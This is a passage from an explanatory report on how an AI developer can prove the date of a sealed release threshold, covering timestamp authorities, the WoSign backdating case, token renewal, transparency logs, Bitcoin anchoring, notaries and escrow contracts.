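US federal law has no equivalent presumption. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party has to offer enough evidence for a court to find that the token is what the party claims it is. Since December 2017, Rule 902(13) has let a qualified person certify in writing that an electronic process produces accurate results, so the party may not need to call a witness for that purpose. The other side can still object on other grounds, such as hearsay, and the judge or jury decides how much weight to give the date. A developer that expects a dispute in an American court should make sure someone will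 be able to explain the authority's clock, keys and procedures years later.

### Wrong clocks and stolen keys

In November 2012, time servers at the US Naval Observatory briefly gave out a date in the year 2000, and many computers that relied on them changed their clocks to match. A timestamp authority that took its time only from those servers would have issued tokens dated twelve years too early.

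*Policy Requirements for Time-Stamping Authorities (TSAs)* (Pinkas, Pope and Ross, 2003) sets rules to prevent this. The authority has to trace its time to a national laboratory that keeps UTC, and detect any drift or jump beyond its stated accuracy. If it finds one, it must stop issuing tokens and warn the people who rely on them. The developer can also protect itself by comparing the token's time with a clock. A matching nonce would not have exposed the error, since a fresh token can still have the wrong date.

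A stolen signing key does more damage, because the thief can sign a token with any date. A reader can then no longer trust any token made with that key, including those the authority issued honestly years before the theft. Adams and colleagues mention two possible ways to tell the genuine tokens from the false ones. The authority may have kept a record of every token it issued, or the developer may have obtained a token from another authority as well, so that a forger would need both keys. The extra token takes one more second to get and is well worth having.

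Someone can also misuse a key without stealing it. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates for websites, and made hundreds of false ones, including one for Google. DigiNotar kept its logs on servers that the intruders had reached, so investigators could not be sure they had found every false certificate. Browser makers stopped trusting the company, and it was bankrupt within weeks.

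A timestamp authority can invalidate old tokens even when it retires a key honestly. When it stops using a key, it revokes the certificate and can give a reason, such as that a newer key has replaced it. If it gives an acceptable reason, tokens made before the revocation remain valid. If it gives no reason, which the developer cannot control, readers have to treat every token signed with that key as invalid.

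### WoSign's certificates from the wrong year

The authority may also lie about the time. The best-documented case involves website certificates rather than timestamps, but the weakness is the same because the company that signs a certificate also writes its date.

From 1 January 2016, industry rules banned new website certificates that used the weak hash function SHA-1. Browsers enforced the ban by reading each certificate's start date. WoSign, a Chinese company, kept issuing SHA-1 certificates in January 2016 but dated them December 2015. The signatures were valid, and browsers accepted them.

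*CA/WoSign Issues*, a public list kept by Firefox's maker, Mozilla, describes how investigators caught WoSign backdating certificates. Three of the certificates contained receipts from public logs, which add their own dates. One had a start date of 20 December 2015 but contained a receipt dated 18 January 2016. The receipt was already inside the certificate when WoSign signed it, so WoSign can't have signed it before 18 January.

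For the rest, the evidence was circumstantial. Investigators found 939 certificates made from the same template, nearly all dated on Chinese working days. But 62 were dated 20 December 2015, a Sunday that was not a working day in China. WoSign had also issued one website a certificate with the newer SHA-256, dated 5 January, and the log receipts for the site's two certificates were 17 seconds apart.

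Mozilla estimated that WoSign had backdated about 67 certificates. According to the PKI Consortium (2016), an industry group, WoSign first denied the allegation and later admitted to 64. It had also bought StartCom, an Israeli certificate issuer, without telling browser makers. In July 2016 a researcher changed one value in a request to a StartCom service and received two SHA-1 certificates dated 20 December 2015.

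Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016) announced that Firefox would reject certificates that either company dated after 21 October 2016. Mozilla also stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, which had audited WoSign. Google (2016) and Apple withdrew their trust too. Mozilla's cut-off depended on dates that WoSign and StartCom wrote themselves, and Ristic (2017) pointed out that nobody could verify those dates without a public log. To deter further backdating, Mozilla threatened to remove both companies immediately and permanently if it found any.

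A timestamp authority that backdated a single token to help one AI developer would be harder to catch than WoSign, which was exposed by dozens of certificates with the same suspicious date and by log receipts it had included in a few of them. A single token would leave no such pattern, and it would pass all of RFC 3161's checks, which verify that the authority signed the time but not that the time is true.

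### Expired certificates and closed services

An honest authority's tokens also become harder to verify as they age. Once the authority's certificate expires, the company that issued it no longer promises to report whether the key has been stolen. Suppose a developer gets a token in 2027 under a certificate that expires in 2032, and opens its record in 2035. Pinkas and colleagues would accept the token only if the reader can establish that the key was never compromised, that nobody can find collisions in the hash function, and that the signature is still too hard to forge. The collision condition is stricter than the mathematics requires for a record sealed before anyone could find collisions, but it is sensible because a reader can't know when someone first found one in secret.

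Timestamp services also close. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and copyright, opened its timestamp service, WIPO PROOF, in May 2020 and charged 20 Swiss francs for a single token. In October 2021 its member states decided to end the service, which issued its last tokens in January 2022. In its notice, WIPO attributed the decision to a fast-changing market, while Managing IP's *WIPO Proof to end in 2022 after poor demand* reported that the director general, Daren Tang, did not think WIPO should compete with private companies.

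WIPO promised to store and validate customers' tokens for five more years, until 31 January 2027, according to *Digital Intellectual Assets*, a page from Singapore's intellectual property office (IPOS). Anyone whose only copy of a token is on WIPO's servers should collect it before then. A customer who has the original file and the token can check them without WIPO's help by downloading WIPO's certificates and running one command in OpenSSL, a free program.

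WIPO's description of the tokens as "indefinitely valid" is too generous. OpenSSL can repeat the calculation forever, but the result is weaker evidence once the certificate has expired or someone can forge the signature. WIPO no longer issues new tokens that could cover the old ones.

Pinkas and colleagues require an authority that closes to destroy its private keys, pass its logs to a reliable party, and arrange for its public key to stay available to readers. The authority should also set money aside to cover these steps if it goes bankrupt. The developer shouldn't rely on any of this, and should store each record with its token, the full set of certificates, and proof that none of them had been revoked when the token arrived.

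### Renewing a token before it weakens

A developer can keep an old token useful by having an authority timestamp the token itself. The standard *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (RFC 4998; Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007) describes two kinds of renewal.

Suppose the developer gets token T1 on c in 2027. In 2031 the signature method behind T1 starts to look weak, so the developer gets a second token, T2, on the hash of T1, from an authority with a stronger method. This step is called timestamp renewal, and anyone who has T1 can do it without seeing the record. In 2036 someone learns to forge signatures like the one on T1. The forger can make new tokens dated 2027, but cannot make T2 cover them. A reader in 2040 checks that T2 is still sound, that T1 was sound in 2031, and that c matches the record.

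Timestamp renewal is not enough if the hash function is failing. Suppose researchers are getting close to finding a different record that also hashes to c. T2 would still prove that T1 existed in 2031, but T1 would no longer show which record it covered. While the old hash function still holds, the developer has to hash the record itself with a new function G:

h = G(r || m)

t = G(T1 || T2)

h' = G(h || t)

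It then gets a timestamp on h', which ties the record, hashed with the new function, to the old tokens. Gondrom and colleagues call this hash-tree renewal. Someone who holds only c cannot do it, because the calculation needs r and m. If the developer has gone out of business or lost its files, the date can't be proved once the old hash function is broken.

Both kinds of renewal have to happen before the break, because a token obtained afterwards proves only that the record existed on the later date. Gondrom and colleagues leave it to the owner of the data, or an archive working for the owner, to follow news about algorithms and act on it. Renewal takes little work, since an archive can put thousands of old tokens into one hash tree and get a single new timestamp on the root. Bouncy Castle's *Class ERSEvidenceRecord* documents free software that performs both kinds of renewal.

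Gondrom and colleagues also warn against timestamping an encrypted file as proof of its contents. With some encryption methods, a person could later choose a different key that decrypts the same file to a different document, and the token would be valid for both. A developer can avoid this by timestamping the sealed commitment, which is binding.

Linked timestamps depend less on signatures. A reader who trusts one widely published link in Haber and Stornetta's chain can check earlier links by recomputing hashes, so a stolen signing key is not enough to insert a false date. Gondrom and colleagues allow other types of timestamp in an evidence record, and point to standards for types that readers can verify without certificates. In 2001, Adams and colleagues listed Haber and Stornetta's patents on linking and on extending a certificate's validity among those that implementers should check, but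 these patents have since expired. The remaining drawback is that someone has to preserve the chain and its published values for readers to check against.

### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

Renewal depends on people hearing that an algorithm is weak before anyone exploits it. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly issued such a warning without naming the algorithms. They said the weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics, but did not give the exact dates of the discoveries. The companies are also bringing forward their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

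Most timestamp authorities sign with RSA or elliptic-curve algorithms, which the post-quantum standards are meant to replace. If a weakness lets an attacker forge these signatures, the attacker could backdate a new token to 2024, and no check on the token would expose it. Readers would have to doubt every token signed with that algorithm, unless a sound later token or a public log had already covered it.

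It is unclear whether things are that bad. The weaknesses might allow forged signatures, or they might only expose encrypted messages. They might affect only short keys, or cost so much to exploit that only governments could try. *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048...* (Bloomingbit, December 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the findings do not break RSA-2048, which is RSA with 2,048-bit keys. If that is right, authorities that use RSA keys of at least that length are probably safe from these findings. Nothing similar is known about elliptic curves.

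The date of the break is also unknown. Suppose a developer has a token from 2024 and gets a new, sound token on it this month. The new token proves that the old one existed in December 2026, before the methods became public, so only someone who already knew the methods could have forged the old one. That is reassuring enough for most developers' records, but less so for those of Anthropic and OpenAI, which know the methods. Nothing suggests that either company has forged a token, but people who check their records have good reason to want evidence that doesn't rely on the affected algorithms.

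Developers should therefore renew their old tokens now, without waiting for the names. The new token has to use different mathematics, because adding an RSA token to an older one helps if the old certificate is about to expire, but not if RSA is insecure. A linked timestamp or an entry in a public log is a better choice, because both rely mostly on hash functions for their security.

Another option is a token with a post-quantum signature, since RFC 3161 does not require a particular signature algorithm. In August 2024, NIST published two post-quantum signature standards, the lattice-based ML-DSA and the hash-based SLH-DSA. In 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains RFC 3161, set rules for using both in the message format that tokens share. An authority still needs hardware that supports the new algorithms, a certificate signed with one of them, and customers whose software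 can read the tokens. A developer can check a sample token to see which algorithm an authority uses.

EU rules may slow the move to post-quantum signatures for qualified timestamps. The European Commission's regulation allows authorities to sign only with algorithms on a list published by the EU's cybersecurity agency, and requires them to keep their keys in certified devices. A developer that can't find a qualified token with a post-quantum signature can get two tokens on the same hash, a qualified one for the legal presumption and a post-quantum one to protect against a break in the older algorithms.

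New algorithms can fail too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that an AI model had found a better attack on HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that experts had examined for two years and NIST was reviewing. The work took the model about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The attack cut the work of recovering a key for the smallest version from 2^64 operations to 2^38. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and the attack does not affect NIST's other candidates. But relying on a single new algorithm is still a risk, which a developer can reduce by getting both an ML-DSA token and an SLH-DSA token on the same hash, since only one of the two algorithms has to remain secure.

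## Entering the hash in a public append-only log

The receipts that exposed WoSign came from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) explains how these logs work and notes that the same method could record any kind of data. Some companies already use it for the software in their private AI clouds, and a developer could use it for c, the sealed commitment to its release threshold.

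A log's operator has a clock and a signing key, as a timestamp authority does. With a log, though, readers can save short summaries of its contents and use them later to check that the operator hasn't rewritten the log.

### From four entries to six

The operator builds a Merkle tree over the entries, like the one a developer can use to seal many records, except that this tree keeps growing. Suppose the log has four entries from other organisations. The operator hashes each one, so that L1 = H(0 || entry 1) and so on, and then combines the hashes in pairs:

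N12 = H(1 || L1 || L2)

N34 = H(1 || L3 || L4)

R4 = H(1 || N12 || N34)

The 0 and 1 are single bytes that distinguish entries from combinations. Without them, someone could pass off the 64 bytes N12 || N34 as an entry, and a log containing only that entry would have the same root as the log with four.

The operator signs the root R4 together with the time and the number of entries. The result is a signed tree head, which is the summary that readers save. On 1 March the developer submits c, which becomes entry 5, and another company adds entry 6. The operator calculates

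N56 = H(1 || L5 || L6)

R6 = H(1 || R4 || N56)

and signs a new tree head for six entries.

To show that c is in the log, the operator provides an inclusion proof, which here consists of L6 and R4. A reader hashes c to get L5, combines it with L6 to get N56, combines R4 with N56, and compares the result with R6.

To show that the first four entries are unchanged, the operator provides a consistency proof, which here is just N56. A reader who saved R4 in February calculates H(1 || R4 || N56) and checks that it equals R6. If the operator had altered entry 2 since then, the new root would have been computed from a different value in place of R4. To pass the check, the operator would need a value that produces the new root when combined with the old R4, which would require finding a collision in the hash function.

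Consistency proofs are longer when the old tree wasn't full. For example, going from three entries to seven takes four hashes. But proofs stay short even in huge logs. A tree with a billion entries has 30 levels, since 2^30 is about 1.07 billion, so an inclusion proof is at most 30 hashes of 32 bytes, or 960 bytes. A consistency proof needs at most one more hash.

Saved tree heads also let readers detect backdating. A reader with the four-entry head from 28 February knows that c was not in the log that day, because c is entry 5. The six-entry head from 1 March shows that c was there by then. If the operator wrote "10 January" next to c, the reader would see that the date was false. A timestamp authority that backdated a single token would leave no such evidence.

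The positions of two entries in the log also show which was added first, without relying on a clock. If the threshold is entry 5 and the test results are entry 9, the developer registered the threshold first, though it could already have had the results.

### Registering a signed statement

Certificate logs accept only certificates from recognised issuers, partly to keep out spam, so a developer can't simply submit c to one. The 2026 internet standard RFC 9943, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues), describes a more general kind of log, designed mainly for statements about software. Engineers usually call the design SCITT, for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust.

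The developer makes a signed statement containing its name as issuer, a subject such as "model A, biological weapons threshold", the content, and a signature over all of these. The developer sends the statement to the log's operator, which verifies the signature, checks that the signer's key traces back to a source it accepts, and confirms that the required fields are present. The operator then applies its registration policy, adds the statement to the log and returns a receipt. The receipt is a signed inclusion proof that anyone with the operator's public key can check offline.

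The policy can accept every authenticated submission, or it can be stricter. Because the operator may take the current state of the log into account, it could refuse a second threshold from the same developer for the same model and hazard. That would stop a developer from registering 101 thresholds in that log under the same subject. The operator must record the policy in the log and give auditors enough information to repeat the checks. It can change the policy at any time, but readers will be able to see the change.

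Birkholz and colleagues call registration "akin to a notarization procedure". Like a notary, the log's operator confirms who signed and keeps a dated record, but it checks a key instead of a person's identity and doesn't have to be able to read the statement. As with a timestamp, registration doesn't make a statement true. A developer could register only some of its statements, so Birkholz and colleagues advise readers to reject any statement that lacks a receipt from a log they trust.

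For sensitive documents, the developer can register a hash in place of the content. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Hash Envelope* (Steele, Lasker and Birkholz, July 2026) standardised a format for this, which lets a reader check the signature without having the document. The format uses an ordinary hash, so the developer should put the blinding value r at the front of the file before hashing, which makes the hash equal to c. The developer should also leave the field for the document's location empty.

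A "detached" payload leaves the content out of the message, but the operator still needs to see the content to verify the signature, according to *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026), a draft of the web interface for these logs. Registering c is safer than registering an encrypted document, which RFC 9943 allows, because an encrypted threshold in a permanent public list becomes readable if the key ever leaks or the encryption fails.

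A receipt depends on a signature, which may weaken. In a later version of the same draft, Birkholz and colleagues explain that a reader can ask the operator for a fresh receipt for the same entry in the same position, signed with a current key. Timestamp tokens lack this remedy, which works only while the log is running. The developer should also save the operator's public key, because the operator may stop publishing it and old receipts can't be checked without it. The draft was still awaiting publication in August 2026, so there may be few compatible services yet.

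### An operator with two lists

A consistency proof catches an operator who changes a list that the reader has already seen, but not one who keeps two lists. Suppose the developer sealed a threshold of 200 tasks, the model completed 250, and the operator offers to help hide this. The operator builds a second tree in which entry 5 is a commitment to 300 tasks, signs its root and shows this tree to a regulator who has never looked at the log before. People who looked in March still see the original, and each list passes every check on its own.

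Engineers call this equivocation. Anyone with signed heads from both lists that have the same number of entries but different roots can prove the fraud from the operator's own signatures, but someone has to hold both heads. Laurie and colleagues mention that readers could compare the heads they have seen, a practice called gossip, but they don't specify how, and they accept that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

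Independent witnesses offer a more dependable defence. A witness is an organisation that stores the last tree head it signed, which takes only a few dozen bytes. When the operator produces a new head, it sends the witness a consistency proof. The witness checks that the new list extends the old one, then signs the new head. Readers accept only heads that enough witnesses have signed.

The number of signatures readers require affects how many witnesses a dishonest operator must corrupt to get two different lists signed. If there are five witnesses and readers require three signatures, the operator can get A, B and C to sign one list and C, D and E to sign the other, so it needs to corrupt only C. If readers require four signatures, any two groups of four have at least three members in common, so the operator has to corrupt three. In general, two groups of q witnesses out of n share at least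 2q − n. However, a stricter rule makes the log more fragile. With four signatures required out of five, the log stalls whenever two witnesses are offline.

Witnesses can sign the time at which they saw each tree head, so the date no longer depends on the operator's clock. They don't read or judge the entries. The developer should store a co-signed tree head along with its receipt.

Under Certificate Transparency, browsers require each certificate to have receipts from several logs, so a dishonest certificate issuer would have to corrupt more than one log operator.

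### A stolen key and a flipped bit

On the evening of 2 May 2020, an attacker broke into the servers of CT2, a log that belonged to the American certificate company DigiCert. Rowley (2020) announced the break-in for DigiCert on a public mailing list the next day, in *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability*. DigiCert controlled the servers with a program called Salt. A recently disclosed flaw let anyone who could reach the central Salt machine give it commands without logging in, and DigiCert's machine could be reached from anywhere on the internet.

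The attacker could have requested the log's signing key. Rowley thought this unlikely, since the attacker was openly running other services on the machines. But DigiCert had no proof either way and assumed that the key had been stolen. The attacker's lack of discretion was part of the evidence, which is uncomfortable because a thief who copied the key and left might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

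Someone with the key could sign receipts for entries that were never in the log. DigiCert therefore advised people to trust only entries covered by the last good tree head, which was from two hours before the attack. Someone who steals the key can't add an entry under a tree head that others have already saved without breaking the hash function. According to the times DigiCert gave, the log stopped accepting entries about 22 hours after the attack.

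On 6 May, O'Brien (2020) announced Google Chrome's response in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*. Chrome can't distinguish an operator's accident from deliberate misconduct, so it treats nearly all failures as deliberate. From 19 May, it would no longer count a CT2 receipt as one from a working log. Websites kept working because every affected certificate also had a receipt from at least one other log. A developer whose only evidence was a CT2 receipt from 3 May would have had no backup, which is a good reason to register c in two logs with different operators.

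In June 2021 one wrong bit ended another DigiCert log, Yeti 2022. Ayer's *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) describes how his monitoring service, Cert Spotter, found the problem. The service downloads every entry and recalculates the root. At 01:02 UTC on 30 June it raised an alert because the root it calculated for the first 65,569,149 entries didn't match the one DigiCert had signed. Ayer saw the alert in the morning, reported it, and later that day traced the fault to entry 65,562,066.

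DigiCert confirmed that a bit had changed before it signed the tree head. Ayer flipped the bits of the entry's correct hash one at a time and found that one flip gave the hash in the tree. A hardware fault or a cosmic ray had probably caused the error.

DigiCert couldn't repair the log. It couldn't find an entry that matched the wrong hash, and it couldn't sign a corrected head for the same number of entries, because that is what an equivocating operator would do. So it closed the log to new entries.

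Consistency proofs would still have worked, as would inclusion proofs for every other entry. Cert Spotter found the error by recalculating the whole tree, but requesting an inclusion proof for entry 65,562,066 would also have exposed it, because the correct hash wasn't in the tree. A developer can therefore easily protect its own entry by requesting an inclusion proof as soon as it registers c. If the proof fails, the developer can register c elsewhere the same day.

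Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of which ended the log.

| What went wrong | Cases | What it could mean for a sealed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The operator issued a receipt but never added the entry | 6 | The developer has a signed promise and no proof |
| The operator added entries later than promised | 5 | The earliest date the tree supports is later than the one on the receipt |
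| The log was down for several days | 5 | Nobody can get a new proof in the meantime |
| The operator signed inconsistent tree heads | 4 | Readers can't tell which list is genuine |
| The operator lost data | 1 | The entry may be gone |
| The log returned an inconsistent entry | 1 | That entry may fail its checks |
| An attacker may have taken the signing key | 1 | Receipts issued after the last good head are doubtful |

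No cause on Ayer's list is operator dishonesty, although the list would not include a deception that went undetected. Several inconsistent tree heads came from mistakes. In 2016 an operator reused a log's key for a test log, and in 2020 someone connected a test log to a live log's storage.

The six missing entries matter most to a developer. A receipt in Certificate Transparency is a promise to add the certificate within a set time, because certificate issuers don't want to wait. Ayer recommends that operators issue no receipt until they have signed and stored a tree head that includes the entry. RFC 9943 forbids an operator to release a receipt before registering the statement. A developer with a choice should prefer a log that works this way.

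A log can also hold valid entries that nobody can read. According to *Retiring DigiCert Log Server (aka "CT1") in Chrome*, a DigiCert log published 1,780 new entries in January 2022 that monitors had been unable to read for seven days, though their receipts were valid throughout. Any monitor that had stopped watching when DigiCert announced the shutdown missed them.

### Anchoring the hash in Bitcoin

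A developer can avoid relying on a log operator by anchoring c in a blockchain. Bitcoin's blockchain is a public sequence of blocks, each containing the previous block's hash, and thousands of computers keep copies. OpenTimestamps, a free service, uses it to date files.

The developer's software mixes the hash with a random value and sends the result to several servers called calendars. Each calendar combines the hashes from all its users in a Merkle tree and puts the root into a single Bitcoin transaction. Once the transaction is in a block, the developer downloads a proof file that lists every hashing step from the original hash to the block's header. A reader repeats the steps and checks the result against any copy of the blockchain.

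Recording a hash in the Bitcoin blockchain leaves no signing key to steal and no single clock to trust. To put a hash into a block from 2027, a forger in 2030 would have to redo the enormous calculation behind that block and all the later ones, and overtake the rest of the network. The proof relies on SHA-256, so it would survive a break in RSA or elliptic-curve signatures. Readers need only the block headers, not the whole blockchain. Each header is 80 bytes and there are about 52,560 blocks a year, which adds up to about 4.2 megabytes a year.

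The date is imprecise, though. The miners who assemble the blocks set their times, and the rules allow a block's time to be up to two hours ahead of the network's. Calendars may also wait hours before sending a transaction, to save on fees. A developer should treat the date as accurate to about a day and finish anchoring the threshold at least a day before testing starts.

The blockchain contains only the root, so a developer that loses the proof file can't reconstruct the path from c to the root. Until the developer downloads the complete proof, only the calendars have the missing steps, and if they all shut down first, the anchor is useless. The developer should download the complete proof as soon as it is ready, usually within a day, and keep copies with the record.

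Bitcoin provides no list of a developer's commitments, so staff could anchor 101 different thresholds without anyone noticing. A log operator can firmly date its tree heads by anchoring them in Bitcoin. This alone doesn't prevent equivocation, because a dishonest operator could keep two versions of the log and anchor the heads of both.

### What a sealed entry gives away

Nobody can read the threshold from c, but a signed statement in a public log shows who registered it, on what subject and when. Suppose a developer registers a threshold just before it tests each model and releases the model about six weeks later. After two or three rounds, a competitor can predict the next launch. If the developer then makes three entries in four days, one for each of three hazards, outsiders may wrongly conclude that its staff keep revising a single threshold after bad results.

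Public logs of web certificates have the same problem. Laurie and colleagues warn that people can search the logs for website addresses that would otherwise be hard to find, and that the wording of an address may show which software a company runs. Storing only hashes doesn't fully solve this. In RFC 9943, Birkholz and colleagues note that someone who compares a log with related databases may be able to work out the order in which a company built, signed and uploaded its products.

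A fixed schedule hides most of this. The developer can collect each week's sealed commitments in a Merkle tree and register only the root every Monday at noon, even if there are no new commitments. The root doesn't reveal how many records the tree contains. Each tree needs a fresh random value as one of its leaves, because an unchanged root would reveal that nothing was added that week.

The drawback is that a threshold written on a Tuesday is not logged until six days later, and the test has to be delayed too if the log is the only evidence of the date. The developer can avoid delaying the test by getting a timestamp token on the Tuesday. Tokens are not published, so only the timestamping authority knows about the request.

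Hiding the subject of a record is harder to justify. A neutral label such as "record 17" conceals the subject from competitors, but it also prevents the public from checking that the developer registered only one threshold for each hazard. An anonymous signing key is worse, because a developer could register a different threshold under each of 101 keys and later claim only the convenient one. It is better for the developer to register under its own name and give each combination of model and hazard a fixed place in the weekly tree. Competitors then see only one root a week, and a regulator can still ask the developer to reveal the entry at a particular place.

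## Depositing the document with a notary or an escrow agent

If a developer loses the record behind a log entry, it can't open the entry when a regulator asks, and neither c nor a timestamp token can restore the record. Treating the failure as a broken promise punishes the company, but the public still doesn't learn what the threshold was.

Depositing the document itself with a notary or escrow agent solves this problem but brings back the drawbacks of Haber and Stornetta's digital safety-deposit box, since the holder can read, leak or lose the record. If the developer plans to reveal a threshold within a month or two, a public hash and several good copies are enough. A deposit is worth the risk when somebody may need the record at a time when the developer can no longer supply it or refuses to. For example, a model might harm people three years after its maker went bankrupt, and an investigator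 might want to read its threshold.

The deposit has to be usable without the developer's help. RFC 8909, an Internet Engineering Task Force standard for depositing domain name records, defines a deposit as the minimum that a third party needs to take over. For a sealed threshold, that means the exact file the developer hashed, the blinding value r, the timestamp token with its certificates, the log receipt, and a page of instructions for recomputing c. Together these would probably fit in a megabyte.

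### What a notary certifies

In the United States, a notary public is often an employee of a bank, law firm or shop whom the state has authorised to witness signatures. If the developer's head of safety signs the threshold in front of a notary in California, the notary checks the signer's identity document, fills in a certificate with the date and a seal, and records the event in a journal. The notary doesn't need to read the threshold and doesn't keep a copy. State law caps the fee at $15 per signature.

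The certificate in this example is an acknowledgment, in which the signer confirms that they signed the document. In a jurat, the signer also swears that the contents are true, but the notary still doesn't check them. California requires a boxed notice on both, saying that the notary verified only the signer's identity and not the truth, accuracy or validity of the document.

Under Rule 902(8) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a US federal court accepts a properly acknowledged document as authentic without a witness's testimony. The developer can use this rule without showing the notary its threshold. It can print c on a sheet above the sentence "This is the hash of our release threshold for model A", and have the head of safety sign the sheet and acknowledge the signature before the notary. The sheet then connects a named person to c on a given date.

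In France, Germany and most of continental Europe and Latin America, a notary is a lawyer whom the state appoints to a public office. A German notary draws up the record, reads it aloud to the people signing it, keeps the signed original and gives them copies. Since 2022, German notaries have also stored electronic copies in a central archive, which keeps them for 100 years. A German court treats the record as full proof that these people made these statements to the notary on that day, although an opponent may try to prove that the notary recorded them wrongly.

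In French law, a "certain date" is one that binds people who did not sign the document. Under Article 1377 of the Civil Code, a private document gets a certain date on the day someone registers it, the day a signatory dies, or the day an official records its substance in an authentic act, such as a notary's. A date that a developer types at the top of its threshold document does not qualify.

German notaries offer authors and inventors a priority deposit. The author declares to the notary that they created a work, such as a manuscript or a computer program, and attaches it. The notary dates the declaration and keeps it with the work. The fee depends on the value of the matter. A developer could deposit a threshold in the same way, and a one-page record would take a few minutes to read aloud. That would be impractical for a 300-page safety case. For a long document, the notary can instead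 write on it the date someone presented it, but the developer then has to keep the original safe.

### Sealed packets and the Soleau envelope

The French Academy of Sciences accepts sealed documents without reading them. The author signs and seals a packet, deposits it with the Academy's permanent secretary, and can later withdraw it or ask for it to be opened. The French magazine Pour la Science (2013) dates the first packet to 1735. Archivists still receive about 50 packets a year and hold three opening sessions, according to The Connexion's *France's sealed scientific secrets are unlocked 100 years after submission*.

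The Académie des sciences requires every author of a joint deposit, while all are alive, to sign any request to withdraw or open the packet. If some have died, the survivors and the heirs together can have it opened but can't withdraw it. The Academy may open any packet after 100 years. If a developer and an independent body made a joint deposit on these terms, the developer couldn't withdraw an embarrassing threshold without the independent body's signature. But it could also refuse to have the packet opened, and the independent body might then have to wait until the Academy could open it after 100 years.

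The paper Soleau envelope held two identical copies of a document, one for the French patent office, INPI, and one for the inventor. *Protecting and managing intellectual property* (Sasiuk and Cayssol, 2022) gives the limit as seven A4 sheets. INPI's *Chiffres-clés de la propriété industrielle* (2017) counted 36,731 deposits in 2016, including 245 through eSoleau, an electronic version that opened on 15 December.

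INPI's *Déposer une enveloppe eSoleau* (2025) explains the electronic procedure. The depositor opens an account, chooses up to 100 files, names the owner and the person signing, picks a storage period and pays. INPI can store the files, up to 2 gigabytes in total, or only a hash of each file, which the depositor's browser calculates. With the hash option, the depositor still has to keep the files unchanged, which a deposit is meant to make unnecessary. A developer that uses this option should put r inside the file before hashing it, and should avoid a file name such as "threshold_200.txt", because INPI keeps the list of files.

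INPI charges €15 to store up to 50 megabytes for five years, and the depositor can extend this in five-year steps to a maximum of 20 years. A sealed threshold would cost €60 for the full 20 years. When the deposit period ends, INPI deletes the deposit and nobody can get the files back.

The envelope gives its contents a definite date, which the depositor can use in a dispute. It creates no patent or other exclusive right, according to Sasiuk and Cayssol and to the *Soleau guide* from MCIPO, Monaco's intellectual property office.

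Before paying, the depositor receives a random return code that appears in none of INPI's documents. Anyone with access to the account and the code can retrieve the files, transfer the deposit or have INPI destroy it. An inventor has no reason to destroy proof of being first, but a developer that set a threshold of 200 tasks and then released a model that completed 250 has a strong reason to destroy the record of that threshold. INPI's list of fees, *Tarifs des prestations* (2024), also includes an escrow service ("entiercement"), which costs €100 for the same amount of storage and €100 for each extension.

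| Arrangement | Who keeps the document | For how long | Can the developer take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US notary public | The developer | As long as it chooses | It never gave it up |
| German notary's record | The notary, then a public archive | 100 years for the electronic copy | It gets copies, and the notary keeps the original |
| eSoleau with stored files | INPI | 5 to 20 years | Yes, with the return code |
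| Academy packet | The Academy | No fixed limit; the Academy may open it after 100 years | Yes, if every author signs |
| Commercial escrow | The escrow agent | While somebody pays | Usually, when the contract ends |

### How a software escrow contract works

Companies that depend on a supplier's software usually get it in a form that only computers can read. To repair it, they need the source code, which the supplier keeps secret. In a software escrow, the supplier (the depositor) gives the code to an agent, who passes it to the customer (the beneficiary) if the supplier fails.

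The *SourceFlex Software Source Code Escrow Agreement* (2000) is a complete contract that SourceFile, a Californian agent, prepared for The Global Name Registry, a London company. The *Single Beneficiary SaaS Escrow Agreement Template* (2020) is a standard form from Escrow London, a British agent, for software that runs on the supplier's servers.

| Step | SourceFile | Escrow London |
|---|---|---|
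| First deposit | A sealed parcel | An upload within 20 business days of signing |
| Updates | Within 30 days of each new version | After each new version |
| Grounds for release | The depositor asks for it, stops trading normally, or is clearly unable or unwilling to meet its obligations | Insolvency, closure, failure to fix a lapse in support within 10 business days, or sale of the software to a firm that won't offer similar protection |
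| How the beneficiary starts | A written notice | A sworn or notarised declaration by one of its officers |
| Time for the depositor to object | 30 days | 10 business days |
| After an objection | The agent waits for joint instructions, a court order or an arbitrator's decision | The agent waits for joint instructions or an arbitrator's decision |
| Length of contract | Three years, then year by year | One year, renewing automatically |

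SourceFile charged $1,000 to open an account, $1,200 a year for each deposit, $400 a year for each beneficiary and $750 for a release request. One deposit with one beneficiary would have cost $5,800 over the first three years, or $6,550 with one release request.

An AI developer can't reuse these forms unchanged for a sealed threshold. Both require a beneficiary who receives the deposit to keep it confidential, so a regulator that obtained the threshold couldn't publish it. SourceFile's contract also protects only beneficiaries that hold a valid software licence from the depositor, which a regulator or campaign group wouldn't have. The developer would have to name the outside body as a beneficiary without requiring a licence, and allow it to publish the record.

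The grounds for release also need rewriting. SourceFile's contract requires the beneficiary to show "with reasonable certainty" that the depositor can't or won't perform, which the parties could dispute. A date is much easier to apply. The agent could release the record to the regulator on 1 June unless the developer has already opened it. Before releasing it, the agent could check whether any record the developer has opened matches c.

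### Levels of verification

Under SourceFile's contract, the agent has no duty to check whether the parcel contains the source code. The agent runs some basic tests, for example that the files are readable and free of viruses, and the beneficiary can pay for a full check. Without a full check, a supplier could get a receipt for depositing blank discs.

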